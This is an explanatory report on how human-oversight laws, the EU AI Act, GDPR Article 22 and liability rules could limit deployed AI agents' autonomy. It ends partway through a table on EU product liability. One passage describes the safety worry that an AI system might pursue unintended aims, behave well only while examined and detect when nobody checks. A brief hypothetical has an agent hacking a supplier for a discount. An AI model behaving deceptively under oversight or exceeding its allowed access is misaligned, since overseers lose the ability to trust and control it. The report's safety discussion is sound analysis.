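# Regulatory and liability levers that could cap the autonomy of deployed AI agents

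## What it means to cap an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. For example, a system that logs in to an account and cancels a subscription is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only explains how to cancel. Because an agent can take many steps without new instructions, lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules that would cap how much it may do before a person has to take part. These rules differ in what they cap, because "autonomy" covers several features of a system, most of which a developer can set separately.

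Definitions of an agent also vary in breadth. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent broadly, as software containing one or more AI models that operates in some environment and takes actions there. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower test to choose the 30 products it documents. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level objective through subgoals, be able to change things on a computer as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions across a range of related tasks. In practice, the second condition meant at least three uses of outside software without step-by-step instructions. A program that only screens insurance claims for fraud could meet the broad definition but fail the fourth condition, so a statute that borrowed the narrower test might not cover it.

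### One insurance claim, two designs

In July 2025, the German insurer Allianz began using a system called Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils during storms and other natural catastrophes. According to Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims*, seven specialized agents share tasks such as checking coverage, verifying the weather, screening for fraud and calculating the payout. A human adjuster then makes the payment decision. Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that total processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from around seven days to less than one.

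Project Nemo is an example of modular deployment, in which separate AI components do short, bounded tasks and are joined by fixed software or by people. Each component receives an input, returns an output and stops. The component that verifies the weather does not need information about whether the customer gets paid, and no single component controls the whole claim.

An insurer could instead give the same claim to a unified long-horizon agent, a single AI system that plans and carries out a long task from start to finish, and tell it only to settle the claim. The agent would read the policy, ask the customer for a photograph of the freezer, wait two days for the reply, look up the storm, find a similar claim from the previous year, open that file too, decide on a sum and pay it. Nobody would have written out those steps beforehand. This is useful when a claim does not fit the form, such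 as when the customer holds two policies. It also makes the system harder to check, because the steps differ from one claim to the next and an inspector cannot test them all in advance.

### Supervision, reach and structure

A rule for the insurer could take at least three forms. It could limit the agent through supervision, by requiring an adjuster to approve every payout. It could limit the agent's reach, by forbidding it to pay out more than $500, open files outside the claim or run for more than an hour. Or it could govern how developers structure their products, by forbidding any single system to both assess a claim and pay it.

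Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy, or how far it operates without supervision, from its "agency", or its power to affect the world. An agent that can only use a calculator has low agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. Giving an agent many tools increases its agency, yet it can still have lower autonomy than the calculator agent if it stops regularly for the user's feedback. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) similarly separates an agent's autonomy from its authority, and presents both as settings for the deploying organization to adjust to the risk.

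An agent's structure also does not determine how closely people supervise it. A unified agent can still have human checkpoints, points at which it must stop until a person approves. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, is a single system that operates websites on a user's behalf, and it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, does comparable work without such approvals once the user has started it. Staufer and colleagues place Comet at the top of their range for autonomy.

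The reverse case is a modular pipeline that runs without human involvement. Thirteen of the 30 products in the Index are business platforms on which customers typically lay out a workflow as a chart and place AI actions at points along it. On six of them, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, a new email or a database change can trigger the finished agent, which then runs on its own. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. Insurers already fully automate some simple claims, including 49.7% of Allianz's pet insurance claims in Germany in 2025.

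A law requiring human approval would not, by itself, favour modular deployment. A unified agent that pauses for approval before each payment would comply, while Allianz's Project Nemo would break the law if its human adjuster were removed, even though its seven components would be just as narrow. Allianz itself may be moving toward longer tasks under supervision. Dataconomy reports that the insurer and the AI developer Anthropic plan custom agents for multi-step work on motor and health claims, with a person in the loop at every stage.

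### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade supervision by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and they treat it as a developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is. To show this, they vary only the user's role and keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

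A user acting as operator plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant can comment and ask for changes but may be unable to take over, because the agent does most of the planning and work. An approver sees the plan but isn't asked about it, and the agent makes contact only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires consent. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise influence the report.

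| Level and user's role | Controls the design must include | Example system, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User does the planning; agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | Control can pass in both directions; shared view of progress | Cocoa, a research system for joint planning |
| 3. Consultant | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
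| 4. Approver | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust | Devin, a software engineering agent |
| 5. Observer | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, an automated research system |

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's internal agents by risk, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels and applies stricter governance to the higher ones. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may run.

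Legislators would have difficulty writing these levels into law, partly because the "user" in this scale may be another AI system. An agent at level 4 could get every approval from a second agent and still count as level 4, so a legal cap would have to specify a human approver. The role names are not standard either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, includes a scale that names the AI's role instead of the user's. Its level 2 "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas the level 3 consultant in the first scale is a person whom the agent consults while it leads the work.

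Whole products are also hard to grade. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research", an option in the same kind of product, at levels 3 to 5. Adjacent levels can also carry nearly the same risk. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can earn money on its own at level 5 but fails to at level 4. If all it lacks at level 4 is one click of approval, the two levels are about equally dangerous. How much protection level 4 gives then depends on whether the approver reads the request before clicking, which the grade does not record.

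### Why some researchers want modular deployment to last

The safety case for modular deployment rests mainly on how the system is structured. AI safety researchers worry that a capable system might pursue aims its developers never intended, and behave well under examination because that serves those aims. To do this, it would need to carry information from one task to the next, take a series of actions that only make sense together, and tell when nobody is checking. A unified agent that works on a task for days may be able to do all of this, while a component that receives one claim, returns a fraud score and keeps no memory can do very little of it. The component's owner can also run it on a thousand old claims and compare the scores with what investigators found.

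K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the fullest version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019). He explains that a developer can constrain a component without understanding its inner workings, by controlling what information it receives, what it retains afterwards, how large the model is, and what narrow task it trains on. Engineers can test components separately, which avoids the doubt that arises when the same function is part of a system that has goals and may have an incentive to deceive. They can also have independent systems check one another's proposals. Drexler also argues that selection should tend to weed out activity that does not serve a component's task, because developers select components for performance on that task and other activity uses resources.

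Modular deployment gives only partial protection. Drexler warns that services joined together may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he sees no clear line between a safe collection of services and an unsafe agent. Modular deployment also affects how a model is used but does not change how developers trained it. This matters if training for effectiveness itself tends to make models behave like agents, as argued in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

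### Whether the market would keep it

Drexler thought that bounded services could do all the work people want from advanced AI, an idea called Comprehensive AI Services. People value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every competence, and AI can also help develop new services. A sufficiently wide collection of services would therefore match the abilities of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do any intellectual task. Combining the same functions in one agent would hide the work of building them without reducing it. On this account, there is no strong commercial reason to prefer the agent.

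Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, had already made the opposite case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which compares agents with "tool AIs" that only supply information and leave every action to a person. The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process left unimproved limits how much faster the whole can run. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs to reach a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. More generally, if the person takes a share *h* of the total time, the largest possible speedup with that person still in place is 1/*h*. Chess provides an example of how the person may eventually make decisions worse as well as slower. In matches between human-computer teams, players at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 their mistakes,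 including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

Allianz's Project Nemo cut processing time from around seven days to less than one, roughly a sevenfold gain or more, and kept the adjuster. If the adjuster's own step got no faster, it took at most about a seventh of the original time. Most of the delay was in other steps, and Allianz could remove it without removing the adjuster. But as those steps shrink, the adjuster's step makes up a growing share of the remaining time, so the next large saving has to come from there.

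Gwern also argues in the essay that agents should be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up, and so should learn better. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting and so behave as a tool. This holds for ability if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, but not for cost, because a buyer also pays for testing, for mistakes and for the damage when a mistake spreads. An insurer with millions of similar small claims, for example, may get little from an agent's extra flexibility.

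The two arguments are largely about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gwern's economic argument is about supervision, and Drexler concedes a good deal of it. Drexler expects competition to push people to give AI fast "tactical" decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading. People would keep the "strategic" ones, where there is time to think and where a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well offer a person excellent options. A 500-dollar claim for spoiled food is much closer to the tactical end. A modular pipeline with no person in it would fit Drexler's model and also avoid Gwern's bottleneck. Gwern and Drexler still disagree about whether one agent will outperform a set of specialists by enough to displace them. The products in the Index do not settle this, because workflow platforms and the more unified chat and browser agents were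 both selling at the end of 2025, and a count of products does not measure how much work each does.

Drexler and Gwern both leave room for law to change this outcome. Drexler thinks someone will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. Gwern accepts that legal regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

Four legal levers could push against that pressure, most of them through supervision. Human-oversight duties require the companies that supply or use an AI system to let a person understand, monitor, override or stop it. Licences and autonomy limits allow an agent to be released or used only with permission or below a set level of autonomy. One example is the "Autonomy Passport" that the Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* urges Congress to create for agents that can handle money, control devices or run code. Mandatory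 human checkpoints legally require human approval before certain actions, which AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists among the technical safeguards under study. Liability makes someone pay for the harm an agent does, although, as *Governing AI Agents* notes, no settled framework yet divides that responsibility among the companies that build, supply and use the agent.

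## What human-oversight laws require of agents

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, meaning those it regulates strictly because of their intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops and supplies the system, to build it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses it professionally, to assign people to do so.

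Suppose a software company sells a retailer an AI agent that recruits staff. Over one weekend, the agent ranks 2,000 applicants, rejects most of them by email and books interviews with the rest. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so both companies will have oversight duties once the rules apply. But those duties restrict such an agent less than one might expect from the phrase "human oversight".

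### What the overseer must be able to do

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the legal text, which lists the requirements. The overseer, here one of the retailer's recruiters, must be able to understand what the agent can and cannot do and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions. The provider must help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The recruiter must also be able to interpret the output correctly, for example to see why the agent ranked one applicant above another. In any particular case, the recruiter must be free not to use the agent, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The system must also have a stop button, or something similar, that halts it in a safe state.

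The provider has to do all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy. A more autonomous system therefore needs stronger oversight, but the article sets no maximum level of autonomy.

Stopping an agent can be harder than stopping a machine. If the recruiter halts this one on Saturday, some applicants will have received a rejection and others will not, and an interview may be in one manager's calendar but missing from another's. Article 14 does not define a safe state, so the provider has to define one for each product. A modular pipeline is easier to stop safely because the recruiter can stop it between components. A unified agent needs some way to complete or undo its current step.

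Article 14 probably also rules out level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user has only an activity log and an off switch, because a recruiter must be able to reverse a particular rejection. An agent at level 4 could comply.

The Act's preamble goes slightly beyond supervision. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints that the system itself cannot override. The provider could meet this by capping how many emails the agent can send per hour. However, recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties of their own.

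### Approval or the ability to intervene

Article 14 does not require the recruiter to approve a rejection before the agent sends it. It lists abilities that the overseer must have but does not specify how often the overseer should use them. Recital 73 similarly refers to helping the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene".

The article requires people to approve an agent's action beforehand in only one case, remote biometric identification. These systems recognize people, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, an agent that recognized a banned visitor at a private venue could not have that person removed on its own, even if other laws allowed the venue to use such a system.

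Police, migration, border and asylum authorities may skip this checkpoint where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who run such searches after the event still may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a court could decide that a person must approve actions that can't be reversed in time. If the agent sends 1,900 rejections in four minutes on Friday night, the recruiter's power to reverse them on Monday may come too late for an applicant who has since accepted a worse job. But the provider could also solve this problem by holding the emails until Monday so that the recruiter has time to intervene. It is also hard to argue that Article 14 already contains a general duty of approval, because the explicit rule for biometric systems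 applies "in addition" to the other measures.

Technical standards could make the duty more precise. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, so providers have to judge for themselves what effective oversight of an agent means.

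### The deployer's staffing duty

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments to the Act kept this duty. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The retailer in this example would have to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide about them.

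Article 26 does not set the number of overseers, the time they must spend or the number of agents one person may watch. It expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Spending one minute on each of the 2,000 applications would take a recruiter more than 33 hours. The retailer bought the agent to avoid that work, so it has a reason to give the recruiter a summary screen and several other agents to watch. This arrangement could comply if the provider's instructions allow it, but a recruiter with the power to intervene may still miss an error.

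### Which agents the duty covers

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to include them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* An agent is classified as high-risk under the same rules as any other AI system, and how long it runs unattended does not by itself determine its classification.

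The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI systems that are regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or safety components of them, if the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that only automates a function, assists the user or improves performance does not qualify.

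Agents are more likely to become high-risk by the second route, a list of uses in Annex III to the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses it names in each area are high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

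Most coding and office agents are not used for any of these purposes. Article 14 requires human oversight of a program that ranks job applicants in ten seconds, but not of an agent that spends 20 hours rewriting a company's accounting software. It would probably not apply to a European version of Allianz's Project Nemo either, because the list's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and Nemo handles claims for spoiled food. The insurer could therefore remove the human adjuster without breaching Article 14.

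Companies that sell agents for general use are in a less certain position. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 6, covers systems with many possible uses. The Commission would consider a system's instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documents together. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes the excluded use.

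For example, if a provider advertised an agent for any office task and published a video of it shortlisting job applicants, the agent would probably be high-risk. The provider could avoid this without changing the agent, by dropping the video and clearly excluding recruitment in every document. Paragraph 12 thus gives providers a reason to sell agents for narrower purposes. This does not necessarily mean shorter tasks, since a highly specialized coding agent can still work alone for a day.

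A customer also takes on the obligations of a provider if it turns a general-purpose system that was not high-risk into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose. This could affect customers of the workflow platforms in the AI Agent Index, who build their own agents from components. A retailer that built a recruiting agent on such a platform might have to meet the design duties of Article 14 as well as the staffing duties of Article 26.

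### Adding a person or dividing the system

A provider cannot remove high-risk status by adding a human checkpoint. According to paragraph 70 of the draft guidelines, classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The recruiting agent would be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection. The retailer would pay for the recruiter's time, and both companies would still have to meet the other duties for high-risk systems.

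Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that do not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, or prepares for an assessment. It also covers a system that detects patterns in past decisions, provided it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability, is never exempt.

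The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. One of its examples is a system for visa applications that converts scanned pages into text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. This system could be exempt as long as it does not rank the documents, hide any of them or label them as more or less useful. A system that points officials to the relevant law could also be exempt because its task is preparatory, but not if it recommends a result for the individual case.

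As paragraph 71 explains, a person's role can matter here only as evidence that the AI system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or merely improves finished human work. Suppose the retailer keeps its recruiters, who read and judge every application, and buys a program that converts CVs into text and removes duplicates. The program's provider could probably claim the exemption. It would then only have to document its reasoning and register the program in an EU database, and neither company would have the high-risk duties for that program. If the program also scored the applicants, it would be profiling them, and the exemption would no longer apply.

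The exemption is an incentive to use AI for small, bounded tasks and leave the assessment to people. That incentive largely disappears when AI components jointly shape the decision, because a component that would have been exempt on its own loses the exemption. Under paragraph 75, the Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The rule extends to "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

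Suppose the software company replaces its recruiting agent with five components, one each to convert the CVs, remove duplicates, score the applicants, book the interviews and write the emails. Without paragraph 75, the company might argue that only the scoring component is high-risk. Under paragraph 75, the five components are still one high-risk system, so the company gains no exemption by dividing the work.

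The modular version may still be cheaper to bring into compliance. A recruiter can understand and monitor five fixed steps more easily than an agent that chooses its own, and Article 14 requires oversight to match the level of autonomy. But if the components come from five suppliers, someone has to gather information from all of them, while a unified agent may have only one supplier. The draft guidelines therefore give little advantage to either a unified agent or a pipeline joined by software.

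The Commission has a good reason for the rule. If providers could get exemptions by dividing a system, they could split an automated decision into small pieces and leave every piece unsupervised, which would not better protect the people affected by the decision. Any law that tries to favour modular deployment by assessing components separately faces this problem.

Under paragraph 76, a separable procedural or preparatory component can keep its exemption if it does not structure or supply outputs that materially influence an individual case. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out. As worded, however, paragraph 90 denies the exemption to any component of an agentic system. Unless the final guidelines reconcile the two paragraphs, the provider of a duplicate detector will not know whether selling it for use inside an agent makes it high-risk. Osborne Clarke, another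 law firm, warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and later extended the consultation to 23 July. Its classification checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to them as a draft in September. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

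### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were originally due to apply to the Annex III uses.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation |
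| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules then in force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The Regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the required authorities and assessment procedures. These setbacks made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The postponement did not weaken the text of Article 14, but companies can deploy recruiting agents without following it until December 2027.

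Under the Act's transitional rules, high-risk systems already on the market before the duties start are generally subject to them only if their design changes significantly. A provider of a fixed component might be able to rely on this exemption for years. It may help the provider of an agent less, since a new underlying model or set of tools could count as a significant change.

### Duties on the models behind agents

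Other parts of the Act already apply to agents. Providers may not supply agents that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, and transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. These rules do not limit how much an agent may do without supervision.

The rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most agents, come closer to addressing autonomy. The strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, partly on the basis of its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's page on agents says these factors could be decisive. They are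 likely to matter most for smaller models that perform well as agents, because the largest models already exceed the training threshold.

Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, including risks from their autonomous capabilities and their use in agents. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to do this, but following it does not give providers the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would. The Commission has not yet requested formal standards for these models.

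These duties apply to the model regardless of how a deployer uses it. An insurer that lets a model settle claims alone for a day would have no more duties under the model rules than if it used the same model to return one fraud score at a time. The model's provider might respond to the risks of autonomy by restricting tool access or monitoring use, but it could also rely on other safeguards. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has sought outside help to evaluate their safety. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

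### Where the law rewards a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The retailer's agent closely fits the second example because it rejected applicants over a weekend while nobody looked at their applications.

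The retailer could use the agent this way only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorizes it, or the applicant has given explicit consent. If the retailer relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The retailer can avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter make the decision, with the agent's ranking as one source of information, whereas under the AI Act the agent remains high-risk either way. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the recruiter's involvement must be meaningful. The recruiter must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider the relevant data, so routinely clicking "approve" would not be enough.

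The Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA disclosed only its general method. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

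The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led to refusal. If Article 22 had covered only the bank's final decision, applicants would have had a gap in their protection, because the bank might not have the information needed to explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to provide it.

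The ruling matters for modular deployment because SCHUFA's score comes from a separate component with a narrow task. If a company splits a decision between a scoring component and a human who nearly always follows the score, the decision may still count as solely automated. The draft guidelines on the AI Act reach a similar result by treating the components as one system. In both cases, splitting the work gives little legal advantage unless a person actually judges the case.

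Article 22 also covers only certain decisions about people, so it does not apply when an agent rewrites software, orders stock or moves files. It would cover a refusal to pay a 500-dollar claim for spoiled food only if the refusal had legal effects or was significant enough for the customer. Where Article 22 applies, it gives a company a reason to keep a person involved, whether or not the system appears on a list.

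In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing this rule to allow a solely automated decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI Omnibus, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not amend the GDPR. The United Kingdom has already loosened its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as human intervention on request, but keeps stricter limits for sensitive data.

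### Oversight rules outside Europe

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required deployers to let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. An agent could therefore have rejected every applicant without human approval, and a person would have reviewed only the cases that were appealed. The legislature postponed the Act and then narrowed it in May 2026, before its duties had begun to apply.

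South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. It classes AI as "high-impact" based on its use in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan screening. Companies that supply or use such systems must arrange for people to manage and supervise them, and must have a risk management plan and measures to protect users. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, and a coding agent would normally fall outside its list of high-impact uses.

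China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 contains a rule similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The rule applies whether the company uses a simple scoring program or an agent. Like Article 22, it gives the company a reason to involve a person in decisions about individuals, but not in an agent's other work.

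In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organizations to decide in advance what an agent may do, limit its access to the tools and data its task needs, and set checkpoints at which a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises them to check regularly whether this oversight works, because reviewers may come to trust the agent too much. The advice extends to the coding and office agents that Article 14 mostly omits, but it is voluntary, so an organization can remove the checkpoints if it finds them too slow.

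## Who is liable for what an agent does

Article 14 leaves out most purchasing, coding and office agents, but anyone harmed by an agent can bring a liability claim, whatever the agent's purpose. Claims come only after harm, so companies decide how closely to supervise an agent beforehand. Having a person approve an agent's actions may lower what the company has to pay, leave it unchanged, or move the cost to the person who approved them, depending on the liability rule.

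Suppose a landscaping company uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a language model from a separate AI developer. The landscaper's usual fertilizer is out of stock, so the agent orders 40 bags of a cheaper product with a similar name. The bags contain a weedkiller that kills any plant it touches. The landscaper's crew spreads it on a client's lawn, and rain washes it downhill, where it kills a neighbour's fruit trees and most of the stock at a plant nursery. A café beside the nursery suffers no damage but loses a week's customers while the nursery is closed. The neighbour, the nursery and the café have no contract with the landscaper or the software company.

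### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The neighbour must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Her strongest claim is probably against the landscaper, whose staff let software choose a chemical and then spread it without reading the label. A court can judge the staff's conduct without deciding whether an AI system can be careless.

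How much checking is reasonable depends partly on its cost. In a US case from 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose it costs the landscaper $1 of its office manager's time to check an order, one unchecked order in 5,000 causes $20,000 of damage, and the manager would notice half of the errors. The check then prevents $2 of expected damage per order, so the landscaper should make it. If the agent improves and only one order in 20,000 goes wrong, the check prevents 50 cents of expected damage and the landscaper may reasonably drop it. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly, but negligence law can allow companies to drop human checks as agents become more reliable. The landscaper could also keep the check only for products it has never bought before.

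The claim can fail if the harm was not foreseeable. The neighbour usually only has to show that a company buying garden chemicals could foresee the wrong one damaging plants nearby, not that the landscaper could have predicted this exact mistake. The harm would be harder to foresee if the agent had broken into a supplier's computer to get a discount. Unforeseeability is therefore a more useful defence for the owner of a unified agent, which can do many things, than for the owner of a component that only compares prices. The defence may weaken as developers publish more reports of agents behaving unexpectedly.

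A negligence claim against the software company is harder to prove, because the company holds most of the evidence about how it designed and tested the agent. The model's developer is further removed and can point out that it had no part in connecting the model to the landscaper's credit card. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers.

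Either company could also argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation. The crew's failure to read the label probably didn't break it, because a designer can foresee that workers are sometimes careless. A deliberate wrong is more likely to. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that courts may treat malicious people's acts, or their alterations to a model, as intervening causes that free the developer from liability. If a resentful employee had told the agent to order weedkiller, the neighbour might be left with a claim against an employee who could not pay.

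The café will probably recover nothing. Its loss is purely economic, meaning that it lost money without injury to its owner or damage to its property. Negligence law in the United States, England and Germany generally does not compensate such losses. For example, after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, the Supreme Court of California ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover their lost income. The nursery can claim because its plants were its property. Many mistakes by office agents, such as missing a bid deadline, cause only economic loss, so negligence law gives third parties little protection against them.

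If the office manager had approved the order, the landscaper could cite this as evidence of reasonable care, but only if the manager had the time and information to spot the mistake. A careless approval would be further negligence. The neighbour could sue the manager personally, but the landscaper would normally pay, because employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. The approval helps the software company more. It can argue that the landscaper had the last chance to stop the order, and courts in many US states would then divide the damages by each company's share of the fault. This gives sellers of agents a reason to include approval prompts, even ones that customers routinely click through.

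### Defective products

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. It is often strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was careless. In the United States, the neighbour could try this claim against the software company, but she would first have to persuade the court that an AI agent is a "product", and courts there disagree about whether software is one.

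She would also have to prove a defect, and a single wrong order may not be enough. An agent might order correctly 4,999 times and then fail, and it might get the same request right when the software company runs it again. In many states, a person who claims a design is defective must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence.

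Looking for an alternative design gives the court a reason to examine how the company built the agent. The neighbour could argue that a separate component should have blocked any chemical with a different active ingredient from the previous order, and that the agent should have stopped for approval before buying a substitute. Both measures are cheap, so the software company would struggle to explain why it used neither. An approval step would lower the company's exposure to liability to the extent that it reduced the risk. A court might still find the design inadequate if the company could foresee that busy customers would approve orders without reading them.

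### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles whether software is a product by expressly including it. The Directive applies to products that companies first supply or use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The cutoff was 9 December until a correction in May 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to earlier products.

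Only individuals can claim for their own losses under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The neighbour's dead fruit trees | Yes |
| Skin burns from the weedkiller, or a medically recognized psychological injury | Yes |
| Damage to a van that the neighbour uses for both work and family trips | Yes, because the Directive excludes only property with an exclusively professional use |
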